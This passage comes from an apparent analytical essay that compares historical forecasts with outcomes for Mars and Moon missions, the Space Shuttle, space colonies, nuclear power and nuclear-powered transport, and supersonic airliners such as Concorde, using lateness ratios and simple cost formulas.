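$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{365} - \frac{1}{687}} \approx 780 \text{ days}$$

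where 365 and 687 are the lengths of the two planets' years in days. A ship that was a few months late would therefore have to wait about two years. NASA's internal schedule for the Moon landing had slipped by a factor of 1.4. The same factor would have moved the Mars landing from 1982 to about 1987, even with full funding.

The cost of a Mars programme would probably have risen too. In 1968 Boeing estimated it at $29 billion, while the White House Budget Bureau put it at $40 billion to $100 billion. Apollo cost about 3.4 times what George Low's committee had estimated, and the same overrun would take Boeing's figure to almost $100 billion. The 1982 forecast is best described as conditional on funding that never came, and NASA would very likely have missed the date even with the money.

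### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle is a useful check on the 1969 planners' forecasts because it is the part of their programme that the government funded. They expected it to make 90 flights a year by 1980, 42 for a space station and 48 for the Moon base. In March 1970 Nixon's science advisers quoted an estimate of $5 million a flight, 1% of the cost of a Saturn V. NASA settled on a cheaper, only partly reusable design in 1972 and raised its estimate to about $10.5 million a flight in 1971 dollars. In 1973 it scheduled 725 flights over 12 years, about 60 a year.

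When Nixon approved the Shuttle, NASA expected it to fly in 1979. It flew in April 1981, a lateness ratio of 1.3. That was about as late as the rest of NASA's projects, but the forecasts of the Shuttle's performance were much less accurate. It made 135 flights in 30 years and never more than nine in one year. Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly calculated in *Nature* in 2011 that each flight had cost about $1.2 billion over its operating years, in 2010 dollars. NASA's 1972 estimate was about $57 million in the same dollars, so the actual cost was about 21 times the estimate.

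Some of that error came from the low flight rate, because NASA had to pay for its launch sites and engineers however often the Shuttle flew. At about 4.5 flights a year and $1.2 billion per flight, the program cost $5.4 billion a year. If NASA had made 60 flights for the same money, each would still have cost $90 million, so the estimate was too low even on the unrealistic assumption that the extra flights added no cost.

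The forecasts of cheap, frequent shuttle flights were capability errors. A shortage of flights would normally count as a deployment error, but NASA couldn't have flown 60 times a year however many customers it had. It had planned to prepare each orbiter for its next flight in about two weeks, but technicians had to inspect thousands of fragile heat-shield tiles and overhaul the engines. The shortest time between two launches of the same orbiter was 54 days. At that pace, four orbiters would have made 27 flights a year.

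Mars planners were already relying on those forecasts. In 1971 NASA engineers designed a cheaper expedition, without nuclear engines, that would leave Earth in 1987 or 1988. It needed 71 launches of a fully reusable Shuttle booster, most of them to deliver fuel. At the real Shuttle's best rate, 71 launches would have taken nearly eight years. The head of NASA's crewed flights also used the need to assemble a Mars ship in orbit as a strong argument for building the Shuttle, according to the catalogue description of *Manned Mars Landing* (von Braun, Rucker and Harris, 1998), a book that reproduces the charts from the August 1969 briefing.

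### O'Neill's colonies

Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, made the boldest forecasts of the Shuttle era. In "The Colonization of Space", published in *Physics Today* in September 1974, he proposed building large cylinders in space that would rotate to simulate gravity, with farmland and towns inside. He thought the first colony, for 10,000 people, could be ready by 1988 at the earliest and would cost about $30 billion, roughly the price of Apollo after inflation. Cylinders 32 kilometres long, which could house millions, could follow by 2008 at the earliest.

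O'Neill's plan depended on getting nearly all the material from the Moon. An object must reach about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth but only 2.4 to escape the Moon. Energy rises with the square of speed, so launching a tonne from the Moon takes about 1/22 as much energy as launching it from the Earth. O'Neill wanted an electromagnetic launcher, which he called a mass driver, to throw lunar soil into space, where workers would extract metal and glass from it. In 1977 he and Henry Kolm demonstrated a small mass driver at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

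The remaining few per cent, including machinery, hydrogen and the first workers, had to come from Earth. O'Neill counted on the Shuttle, and on larger rockets built from its parts, to carry it cheaply. His plan relied on NASA's figures, which were wrong by a factor of 20, though he could hardly have known that in 1974. In 1975 he suggested that the colonists could pay their way by building satellites to collect solar power and beam it to Earth, a scheme that also depended on low launch costs.

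Other estimates grew within a year of O'Neill's article, before anyone had built anything. In 1975, a NASA-sponsored summer study with O'Neill as technical director designed a ring-shaped colony, also for 10,000 people. Its members estimated that the colony would take 22 years to build and cost $190.8 billion, about five times O'Neill's first figure after adjusting for inflation.

O'Neill's dates also depended on government funding that never came, but money alone would not have made a colony possible by 1988. Besides cheap launches, he needed a closed system of plants, air and water that could keep thousands of people alive. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a greenhouse complex in Arizona, for two years. Oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14%, and the managers had to pump more in. O'Neill's forecast was less feasible than von Braun's because most of what it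 required had never worked at any scale.

### Plans for the Moon and Mars in late 2026

Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. In 2026 NASA launched four astronauts around it on Artemis II (Scientific American, *How China could still win the new moon race*). NASA had planned to land on the next flight, Artemis III, but early in the year it made that flight a 2027 test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV in 2028 (Chandra, 2026, *Artemis Rewritten*). SpaceX and Blue Origin are both developing landers, and NASA will choose between them after testing (CBS News, 2026, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*). In October NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged a range of challenges but kept the goal of landing by the end of 2028 (Aviation Week, 2026, *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans*). China's space agency is aiming for a crewed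 landing around 2030 and says work on the rocket, spacecraft and lander is going smoothly (Zhao, 2026, *China steps up preparations for planned 2030 crewed lunar mission*).

NASA also wants a permanent human presence on the Moon by 2032, according to ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026). If it succeeds, the Moon base will have taken 63 years from the 1969 plan instead of the planned nine.

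NASA has no official date for a Mars landing. SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, said in 2017 that he hoped to land cargo ships there five years later, in 2022. In February 2026 he shifted the company's focus from Mars to building a city on the Moon, which he thought might take less than 10 years, compared with more than 20 for one on Mars. That December he hoped to land an uncrewed Starship, the company's giant reusable rocket, on Mars in five to six years, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). Starship has reached orbit but must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly missions to the Moon or Mars, as Jones reports in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026).

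### Scoring the forecasts

The last column shows what each forecast would score if its funding condition were ignored.

| Forecast | Date named | Position in December 2026 | Main reason for failure | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Braun 1954: people ready for Mars | About 2050 | Too early to judge | None | None yet |
| Von Braun 1969: Mars landing | 1982 | Not yet | Funding condition | At least 4.4 |
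| Option II 1969: Mars expedition | 1986 | Not yet | Funding condition | At least 3.4 |
| NASA plan 1969: Moon base | 1978 | Not yet | Funding condition | At least 6.3 |
| NASA 1972: first Shuttle flight | 1979 | 1981 | Capability | 1.3 |
| NASA 1973: about 60 Shuttle flights a year | 1980s | Never more than nine | Capability | None |
| O'Neill 1974: colony of 10,000 | 1988 | Not yet | Funding condition, then capability | At least 3.7 |

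These forecasts did about as badly as Simon's forecast that machines could do any work, which scores at least 3.3, if we ignore the conditions attached to them. The space planners look much better once we allow for those conditions, partly because their agency had to state a budget with every date. Simon named no budget, so his error can't be excused in the same way. Lack of funding seems to explain only part of the planners' error, though, since they got the money for the Shuttle and still misjudged what it could do.

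Von Braun's 1954 estimate is the only Mars forecast in the table that could still prove right. He based it on the difficulties the crew would face, at a time when he knew less about rockets than he later would.

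## Nuclear electricity and nuclear-powered transport

In 1969 von Braun proposed Mars ships with nuclear engines, a type NASA had already run on the ground. By then fission was powering submarines and supplying a little of the world's electricity. Unlike fusion forecasters, who had to guess whether their machines would ever work, fission forecasters started with working reactors. They mostly predicted what else reactors could power, how many people would buy them, and at what price.

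### "Too cheap to meter"

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected those children to travel effortlessly, live much longer and know of great famines only as history.

There is strong evidence that Strauss was talking about fission, although the nuclear industry has often argued that he meant fusion. In 1980 a trade group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, suggested that he had left out the source of the power because the government's fusion programme was still secret. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, finds nothing in Strauss's papers to support the fusion claim. Strauss's staff had suggested topics from the civilian fission programme, and the speech was about fission.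 A few days later, reporters on the radio programme *Meet the Press* asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. Strauss repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". He was far more cautious about fusion when he discussed it in public in 1955.

But Strauss wasn't giving the official view. He told the science writers that a serious government body shouldn't make predictions and that he was speaking for himself. The electricity companies disliked the phrase, and the president of one in Cleveland called it "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Most of the cost of nuclear power is the cost of the plant. If a plant costs $K$ dollars per kilowatt of capacity, its owners pay a fraction $r$ of that each year in interest, repayments and taxes, and it runs for $h$ hours a year, then

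$$\text{plant cost per kilowatt-hour} = \frac{K r}{h}$$

At an optimistic $200 per kilowatt, with $r$ at 12% and $h$ at 7,000 hours, the cost of building the plant alone adds 3.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) to each kilowatt-hour. Time put the cost of American electricity in 1955 at 3 mills, so power from this plant would have been more expensive even with free fuel. American delegates at that year's Geneva conference hoped only to reduce the cost of nuclear power to 4 mills by 1970.

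### Forecasts of American capacity

The Atomic Energy Commission's own forecasts were modest at first. *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962), its report to President Kennedy, predicted that nuclear power would be competitive by 1968 in places where other fuel was expensive. It also forecast about 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980, roughly the output of 40 large reactors. The United States passed that level in 1976.

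The forecasts went wrong once the industry began growing quickly. General Electric and Westinghouse sold several early plants at fixed prices that made reactors look cheaper than they were, and the companies took large losses on them. American utilities then ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. The AEC kept raising its forecasts, and the magazine Resources observed in the late 1960s that the top of each forecast range tended to become the bottom of the next.

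| Forecast | Capacity forecast (GW) | Actual capacity (GW) | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC 1962, for 1980 | 40 | 52 | 0.8 |
| AEC 1967, for 1980 | 120 to 170 | 52 | At least 4.5 |
| AEC 1972, for 2000 | 825 to 1,500 | 98 | At least 1.9 |
| AEC 1974, for 2000 | At least 850 | 98 | At least 2.0 |
| Energy Research and Development Administration 1975, for 2000 | At least 625 | 98 | At least 2.0 |

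The last two forecasts come from an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* gives the actual figure for 2000 and attributes a forecast of 1,200 gigawatts to the Energy Information Administration. That forecast was probably the AEC's, because the Energy Information Administration did not open until 1977 and the number fits the range the AEC forecast in 1972.

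Lateness ratios are a poor guide to how wrong the forecasts of nuclear capacity were. The AEC's 1967 forecast was about three times too high and its 1972 forecast at least eight times too high, yet the 1972 forecast, which looked further ahead, has the lower ratio. The United States still has just under 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2026, about as much as in 1990, and the whole world has roughly 380.

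### Why utilities built so few reactors

Part of the error came from overestimating growth in total electricity demand. American generating capacity of all kinds grew from 102 gigawatts in 1955 to 480 in 1975, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*. That is 8% a year, and another 25 years at the same rate would have brought it to about 3,300 gigawatts. The actual total in 2000 was around 810, less than the AEC's lowest 1972 forecast for nuclear capacity alone. Demand grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones.

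Slow growth in demand can't fully explain why nuclear capacity fell short of the forecasts. Nuclear plants made up 12% of American generating capacity in 2000. Even if total capacity had reached 3,300 gigawatts, that share would have been about 400 gigawatts, half the AEC's lowest forecast. In the late 1970s the share was only 9%, according to *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power*, a study by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office.

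Higher construction costs explain much of the rest. Forecasters in the mid-1960s expected plants to cost about $290 per kilowatt in 1979 dollars, but plants finished in the 1980s cost about $2,225. With the same 12% annual charge and 7,000 operating hours a year as before, the construction cost per kilowatt-hour rises from 5 mills to 38.

Supporters of nuclear power usually blame regulation for this. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had to properly consider each plant's environmental effects. Opponents challenged plants at licensing hearings, and regulators ordered expensive changes to half-finished reactors, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Others blame the companies, which scaled up their designs before gaining much experience with smaller ones. Utilities also delayed many plants themselves because they no longer needed the power or couldn't borrow the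 money.

Three Mile Island can't have started the decline, because utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and the accident. The other causes are hard to separate, because any delay adds interest. If a company spends money evenly over $T$ years of construction and borrows at an interest rate $i$, the final bill is larger than the amount spent by a factor of

$$\frac{e^{iT}-1}{iT}$$

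Interest at 6% over six years of construction adds about 20% to the cost of a nuclear plant. Interest at 12% over twelve years, which is closer to conditions around 1980, more than doubles the cost. A lawsuit, a redesign or a fall in demand could cause such a delay.

France shows that a country could build reactors very quickly. Its state-owned utility built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs, and nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from under 10% in 1974 to about 75% in 1990. The American forecasts were therefore wrong about deployment, and so was a British plan, announced at Geneva in 1955, to get 40% of the country's electricity from reactors by 1975. The share that year was about 10%, and it has never reached 40%.

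Reactors have also remained expensive to build since the conditions of the 1970s passed. The owners of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia planned to open them in 2016 and 2017 for about $14 billion. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than twice as much.

Safety was a foreseeable problem. At Geneva in 1955 Edward Teller and two colleagues warned that a reactor accident might force people to evacuate a large city and leave the site "a forbidden area for years to come". Soviet authorities evacuated the city of Pripyat after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and people still can't live there.

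### The fast breeder reactor

Ordinary reactors use less than 1% of mined uranium. Almost all natural uranium is uranium-238, which doesn't sustain a chain reaction. In a breeder reactor, some of the neutrons from the chain reaction turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which can sustain one. A fast breeder doesn't slow its neutrons, so each fission yields enough spare neutrons to make more fuel than the reactor consumes.

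Breeder reactors had worked on a small scale before most of the forecasts. An experimental breeder in Idaho generated the first useful amounts of nuclear electricity in 1951 (Holl, Anders and Buck, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, 1986). According to *Modern Power Systems*, a leading nuclear spokesman in the early years said that new technologies took about twenty years to reach practical use and that the breeder would too. In 1962 the AEC told Kennedy that only breeders would really solve the problem of energy supply for future generations. In 1971 President Nixon promised a demonstration plant by 1980, but Congress stopped funding it in 1983, before construction was properly under way.

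Breeders work, but most utilities have had no reason to buy them. The AEC expected uranium to become scarce because it expected many ordinary reactors to be built. A one-gigawatt reactor uses about 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year, so 825 of them would use 165,000 tonnes, nearly three times what the world's mines produce today. Far fewer were built, and uranium stayed cheap. The forecast for breeders depended on the forecast for ordinary reactors, much as O'Neill's plan for space colonies depended on NASA's figures for the Shuttle.

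Governments also worried that plutonium from breeders could end up in bombs. The reactors are difficult to run because most use liquid sodium, which burns in air. France closed its large breeder, Superphénix, in the late 1990s after years of faults. But a Soviet breeder has supplied electricity since 1980, and Russia started a larger one in the 2010s, so Modern Power Systems is too harsh in calling the breeder still speculative for civil power.

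### Submarines

The submarine *Nautilus* was the great success of nuclear transport. Hyman Rickover, the naval officer in charge, aimed to have it ready for sea by January 1955, and it sailed under nuclear power on the 17th of that month. He had tested a full prototype of its reactor on land in Idaho in 1953.

A diesel submarine's engines need air, so it has to come up regularly or run on batteries. A reactor needs no air, so *Nautilus* could stay submerged for weeks. In 1958 it travelled under the ice to the North Pole. Navies were willing to pay a great deal for this ability. Every submarine in the US Navy is now nuclear-powered, and Russia, Britain, France, China and India also have nuclear submarines.

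The same work led to the first large American nuclear power station, Shippingport, near Pittsburgh. When the Eisenhower administration decided that a reactor for an aircraft carrier would be too expensive, the AEC removed the naval features from the design and gave the project to Rickover. Officials said in 1955 that the station would start delivering power in 1957, and it did. Holl and colleagues note that some people had doubts about building a full-scale plant that had no chance of producing power at an economic price.

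### Merchant ships

President Eisenhower wanted a dramatic way to advertise peaceful uses of nuclear power, such as a surface ship with a version of a submarine's reactor. The government launched the nuclear-powered *Savannah* in 1959. It carried passengers and cargo from 1962, and its reactor worked well. But it cost about $47 million to build, more than half of it for the reactor and fuel, and about $2 million a year more to run than a conventional ship. Its sleek hull also left awkward spaces for cargo. The government took it out of service in the early 1970s.

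The *Savannah* showed that shipping companies had little reason to copy it while oil was cheap. This didn't refute a forecast, because no one had promised that the ship itself would make a profit. Germany and Japan each built one nuclear merchant ship and later removed the reactor.

Soviet delegates at the 1958 Geneva conference judged the market for nuclear ships correctly. Time reported them as saying that nuclear power was uneconomic for most ships but made sense for an icebreaker, which works far from fuel supplies. The first Soviet nuclear icebreaker, the *Lenin*, entered service in 1959. Russia still runs a fleet of nuclear icebreakers and is building more.

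### The nuclear aircraft

The US Air Force wanted a nuclear-powered bomber for much the same reason the Navy wanted nuclear submarines. Such a plane could stay in the air for days and reach any target in the world without refuelling. The Air Force began studying the idea in 1946 and worked on it with the AEC until 1961. GAO auditors then reconstructed the history of the programme, which had cost $1,040 million without producing a prototype aircraft.

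A jet engine compresses air, heats it and expels it at high speed. The engineers planned to heat the air with a reactor instead of burning fuel. General Electric worked on a "direct cycle", in which the air flowed through the reactor. In Pratt & Whitney's "indirect cycle", liquid metal carried heat from the reactor to radiators in the engine.

The promised date of the first nuclear-powered flight moved almost as fast as the calendar.

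| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First nuclear flight | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1952 | Air Force | 1956 or 1957 | 4 to 5 |
| September 1955 | General Electric | Second half of 1960 | About 5 |
| April 1957 | Air Force | Late 1963 or 1964 | About 7 |
| July 1960 | Programme's managers | Mid-1965 | About 5 |

The engineers did make progress. In November 1954, Oak Ridge ran a small experimental reactor at the temperatures a jet engine would need. In January 1956, General Electric ran a jet engine on the ground using only heat from a reactor, and by early 1961 it had started two engines and brought them up to normal speed on nuclear power alone. A converted B-36 bomber, powered by ordinary engines, made 47 test flights, some with a small working reactor on board to test the shielding.

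The main difficulty was weight. A reactor gives off neutrons and gamma rays that would kill the crew, and stopping them takes thick layers of heavy material. Picture a spherical reactor of radius $R$ inside a shield of thickness $t$ and density $\rho$. The shield's mass is

$$M = \frac{4}{3}\pi\rho\left[(R+t)^3 - R^3\right]$$

A shield 0.7 metres thick that weighs 3 tonnes per cubic metre has a mass of about 20 tonnes around a reactor with a radius of half a metre, and 49 tonnes around one with a radius of one metre. A submarine can carry that weight easily, but an aircraft has to lift it. Aircraft designers saved weight by splitting the shield between the reactor and the crew compartment. This left much more radiation outside the crew compartment, so they had to find out how it would affect tyres, oils and electronics.

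Each design had a serious drawback. Air is a poor coolant, so the direct cycle needed a large reactor and therefore a heavy shield. Liquid metal allowed a smaller reactor, but in 1959 the AEC noted that nobody had used the chosen coolant in a reactor and that Pratt & Whitney had never built a reactor.

The reactors also weren't hot enough. General Electric expected one version of its engine system to produce about 26,000 pounds of thrust with air at 1,500 degrees Fahrenheit, and a better one to produce 42,000 pounds at 1,700 degrees. Reaching the higher temperature depended on fuel materials still under development. The Air Force had asked in 1955 for a bomber that would cruise on nuclear power and reach supersonic speed near its target. By the end of 1956 the bomber's expected weight had risen and its expected supersonic range had fallen, and the government cancelled that version of the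 bomber.

There was also no safe place to fly a nuclear-powered aircraft. In 1957 a committee on hazards advised against flying a reactor over the continental United States if a crash could release significant radioactivity. A year later the AEC refused to allow a flight base at its test station in Idaho, where it was already spending $8 million on a building for testing the flight engines. As of 1962, the building had been useful only for storage.

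Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961. He told Congress that the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote" and that even a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion.

The programme's supporters in Congress blamed indecision. The GAO auditors counted eight changes of emphasis between 1952 and 1961 and thought such a complex project needed steadier goals. But Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, wrote in 1959 that the programme had spent most of its money on shortcuts to an early flight and very little on a high-performance reactor. As a result, it was still at least four years from flying something that could "just barely fly". York's explanation fits the technical record better, because steadier goals would have saved money but wouldn't have made the shield lighter.

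Some of the outsiders forecast better than the people running the programme. In 1948 a review group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that nuclear flight would take 15 to 20 years and $2 billion, according to the chronology in *Giving Wings To The Atom*. When Kennedy cancelled the work, the managers were aiming for 1965, 17 years after that estimate, and the money already spent plus the further $1 billion in Kennedy's estimate came to about $2 billion. In June 1955 an Air Force advisory committee warned that a bomber due in 1964 might be three to five years late. Two years later the Air Force itself expected the bomber between 1966 and 1969. But another group of reviewers became more hopeful after a two-day visit to the laboratories in March 1955.

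When a congressional subcommittee pressed Eisenhower for target dates, he replied in March 1958 that the work needed materials and techniques beyond present knowledge, so any date would be "somewhat arbitrary". The Air Force's 1952 forecast now has a lateness ratio of at least 14.8, but that figure mostly reflects the decades in which nobody was trying. If the 1965 date had held, the ratio would have been 2.6.

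The nuclear aircraft has one recent successor, Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik. In October 2025 Russia announced that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres. A missile has no crew to shield, so even a successful flight wouldn't show that the nuclear-powered bomber could have worked.

### The nuclear rocket

In a nuclear rocket, a reactor heats hydrogen, which leaves the nozzle at about 8 kilometres per second, compared with about 4.4 for the exhaust of the best chemical rockets. By Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, a chemical rocket needs about 1.5 tonnes of propellant for each tonne of final mass to change its speed by 4 kilometres per second, while a nuclear rocket needs about 0.65 tonnes. The reactor and the bulky hydrogen tanks cancel some of this advantage.

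The AEC and its partners tested about 20 rocket reactors in the Nevada desert between 1959 and 1972, including those for NERVA, the engine NASA hoped to fly. In 1969, one engine started 28 times. NASA planned a test flight for about 1967, but the government cancelled the flight in 1963. It ended the whole programme in 1973, after spending about $1.4 billion.

NERVA came much closer to success than the nuclear aircraft. It didn't have to lift off from the ground, its crew could sit far from the reactor behind a long tank of hydrogen, and it needed to run for only about an hour at a time. But it had no mission, because Nixon had turned down the Mars expedition that would have used it. It's also unclear how reliable the engine would have been, since nobody has flown a nuclear rocket of this kind and the fuel in the test reactors tended to crack and erode.

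NASA and the Pentagon's research agency planned to test a new nuclear rocket in space in 2027, but cancelled the project in 2025. In March 2026 NASA announced Space Reactor-1 Freedom, a different kind of nuclear spacecraft, in which a reactor generates electricity for the engines. NASA plans to launch it towards Mars by the end of 2028.

### Nuclear excavation

American scientists also proposed to dig harbours and canals with nuclear bombs. At Geneva in 1958, Gerald Johnson of the Livermore laboratory suggested exploding one in oil shale, and calculated that a $5 million explosion would free $50 million worth of oil. A test in Nevada in July 1962 dug a crater about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep within seconds, but spread fallout over several states. A 1963 treaty banned explosions that sent radioactive debris across borders. The government ended the programme in 1977, having dug no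 harbours. This was a deployment error, because the bombs moved earth as cheaply as their promoters had said but hardly anyone wanted to live near the blast sites.

### The competition

Most of these machines worked, and the forecasts failed because people had alternatives. The bomber was the main one that didn't work, but it also had rivals. While its engineers struggled with the shield, others built long-range missiles and jet bombers that could refuel in the air. Defense officials argued in 1959 that a nuclear aircraft made with existing materials would perform worse than an ordinary one. The *Savannah* had to compete with ships that burned cheap oil, and nuclear power stations had to compete with cheap coal.

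The AEC more or less admitted this omission in the letter that introduced its 1962 report. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told Kennedy that the commissioners had not tried to assess how major research might change the economics of other energy sources. They were comparing future reactors with existing coal plants. Submarines were the one case in which the competing technology could hardly catch up, because a diesel engine can't run without air.

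## Supersonic airliners

Concorde, a British-French airliner, carried passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound for 27 years. In 1967 officials in both countries expected to sell hundreds by 1980. Only 14 went into service, all with the two countries' state-owned airlines. The nuclear merchant ship *Savannah* also worked well, and few similar ships were built, but nobody had forecast large sales for it.

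### The forecasts

In 1959 a British government committee recommended developing a long-range airliner that would cruise at 1,200 miles per hour. It claimed airlines would want 500 of them by 1970. According to San José State University's history of the project, government researchers had apparently made up that figure.

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build a supersonic airliner together. *The Engineer* reported the next month that they expected it to fly in 1966 and be ready for service in 1970. By March 1966 the manufacturers planned to finish three a month from 1972, which would have made 324 by the end of 1980. NZPA's *130 Concords To Meet Costs* said 130 sales would recover all costs, including research. The CIA's *The Supersonic Transport Race* (1967) said more than 130 sales would be needed to pay for the tooling alone.

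President Kennedy announced an American competitor in June 1963, and the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, later the Federal Aviation Administration) ran the programme. Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with the 2707, which would carry 300 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound. Around 1960, the Boeing engineers Goodmanson and Romberg had written in *Trends in Commercial Air Transport* that supersonic aircraft would probably carry most long-haul traffic. *The Supersonic Transport*, written in about 1967 by Powers and Power of the FAA, forecast that the 2707 could enter service before the end of 1974. They expected the government to recover its $1.2 billion once Boeing had delivered 300 aircraft.

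| Forecast | Supersonic airliners expected | Number in service |
|---|---|---|
| British committee, 1959 | 500 by 1970 | None |
| Airline industry conference, 1967 | 1,250 between 1972 and 1978 | Fewer than 30 |
| Concorde's British sales manager, 1967 | Possibly 400 Concordes by 1980 | 14 |
| British and French officials, 1967 | 350 Concordes by 1980 | 14 |
| FAA staff, about 1967 | Up to 1,200 by 1990 | 14 Concordes, no American aircraft |
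| Sir George Edwards, 1971 | 1,500 Concordes and successors by 2000 | 14 |

FlightGlobal reports the conference forecast and published a letter quoting Edwards, who chaired the British manufacturer. The officials' figure comes from Aviation Week's *Concorde Prototypes In Production (1967)* (2015). British ministers were more reluctant to give a number. When a member of parliament asked in 1968 how they had arrived at an estimate of 450 sales, one minister replied that they had made no forecast of total sales (Hansard, the parliamentary record, 1968).

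The forecasts for 1980 were at least 25 times too high, compared with 8 to 15 times for the Atomic Energy Commission's 1972 forecast of nuclear capacity.

### How the aircraft turned out

The French-built prototype of Concorde first flew on 2 March 1969, and passenger flights began on 21 January 1976. The first flight took seven years instead of the forecast four, and entry into service took 14 instead of eight, so both forecasts have a lateness ratio of about 1.8. That is higher than the Space Shuttle's 1.3 but much lower than the 4.0 for Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion.

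In 1962 the two governments expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million. The estimate rose to £450 million, plus £50 million for contingencies, by February 1967 (Hansard, 1967), and to £1,065 million by the end of 1973, or £575 million in 1962 prices (Hansard, 1974). Adjusted for inflation, the 1973 figure was about 3.6 times the original estimate. Apollo similarly cost 3.4 times the Low committee's figure.

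Boeing never finished a prototype of the 2707. Its wings were supposed to swing forward for landing and back for fast flight, but the mechanism made the aircraft so heavy that it could have carried almost no payload. According to AirlineRatings, Boeing gave up the swinging wings in October 1968, and 26 airlines had reserved 122 delivery positions. Both houses of Congress voted against further funding in March 1971. The FAA's forecast was partly a capability error, because nobody had shown that an airliner of that size and speed could work. The forecast of Concorde's sales was a deployment error, because the aircraft could do what its makers had promised but hardly any airline wanted it.

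The Soviet Tu-144 flew first, on 31 December 1968. The Soviet government had said that its airline, Aeroflot, would need only 10 or 20, and its factories built 16. This was the most accurate figure anyone gave, though it was a state plan rather than an estimate of what customers would buy. One Tu-144 crashed at the Paris air show in 1973. Regular passenger flights began in November 1977 and lasted only about seven months.

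### The Oklahoma City tests

An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns the pressure waves it makes. The waves merge into shock waves that trail behind it like the wake of a ship, so everyone along the route hears a boom, and not only the people below the point where the aircraft passes the speed of sound. The sudden rise in pressure, $\Delta p$, weakens with the aircraft's height $h$ roughly as

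$$\Delta p \propto h^{-3/4}$$

Doubling the height therefore weakens the boom by only about 40%. A heavier aircraft makes a stronger boom, so designing an airliner to carry more passengers tends to make the boom worse.

To learn how much sonic booming people would tolerate, the US government sent fighter jets over Oklahoma City eight times a day from February to July 1964, producing 1,253 booms. The city was a favorable place for the test. One in four jobs there was in aircraft manufacturing, and the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate, according to Slate (2014). Residents still made 655 complaints in the first week.

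*Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports the results of a survey in which researchers interviewed almost 3,000 adults three times without telling them it was about booms. Pressures are in pounds per square foot, and one pound per square foot is about a two-thousandth of normal air pressure.

| Interview | Typical boom under the flight path | More than a little annoyed | Could live with eight a day |
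|---|---|---|---|
| After 11 weeks | 1.13 | 37% | Over 90% |
| After 19 weeks | 1.23 | 44% | 81% |
| At the end | 1.60 | 56% | 73% |

More than 40% of residents believed that the booms had damaged their homes, although engineers found no significant damage to the houses they had fitted with instruments. Jalopnik's *Why The Air Force Bombarded Oklahoma City With Sonic Booms* reports that 9,594 people complained of damage to buildings. The FAA paid 229 of them a total of $12,845.

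Powers and Power emphasised that most residents thought they could learn to live with the booms. They also wrote that people come to accept a boom as they do a car backfiring. The survey gives little support for this, because annoyance rose and acceptance fell over the months. The booms also grew stronger during that time, so the survey can't show whether people were losing patience or just reacting to louder noise. It probably understated the problem, because none of the booms came at night and the city depended on aviation more than most.

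Even 73% acceptance would have left about 1.3 million opponents along a single route from New York to Los Angeles. Borsky's sample covered people up to 16 miles from the flight path on either side. A strip that wide between the two cities covers about 80,000 square miles and, at the average American population density of the time, would have held nearly five million people.

In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) attributes the decision partly to surveys in which people called the jets too noisy.

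### Why airlines didn't buy Concorde

The Mercatus Center, a research group that favours free markets, argued in 2016 that the ban limited the market for supersonic aircraft. The ban did remove some possible routes, but the 1967 forecasters had allowed for that. The officials who projected 350 sales warned that a ban could cut the number by up to 40%, which would still leave 210. According to the CIA's report, the sales manager who forecast 400 sales assumed no supersonic flight over land, a 25% surcharge on tickets and a competitive American aircraft within three years of Concorde's entry into service. He called these assumptions "pessimistic". The American aircraft never entered service, so Concorde faced less competition than he had assumed. The Tu-144 is further evidence that sonic booms weren't the only obstacle, because its one passenger route ran over land, between Moscow and Alma-Ata.

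His list left out fuel. Concorde used roughly as much fuel to cross the Atlantic as a Boeing 747, which had more than three times as many seats, and the price of oil about quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. This made Concorde far more expensive to run, but it can't explain the lost American orders, because Pan American and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, months before the oil crisis. The ban also came shortly after they withdrew, but the FAA had proposed it in 1970.

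The forecasters seem to have overestimated what passengers would pay to save time. If an ordinary ticket costs $F$, the surcharge is a fraction $s$ of that and the flight saves $t$ hours, the faster flight is worth buying only for someone who values an hour at more than

$$v = \frac{sF}{t}$$

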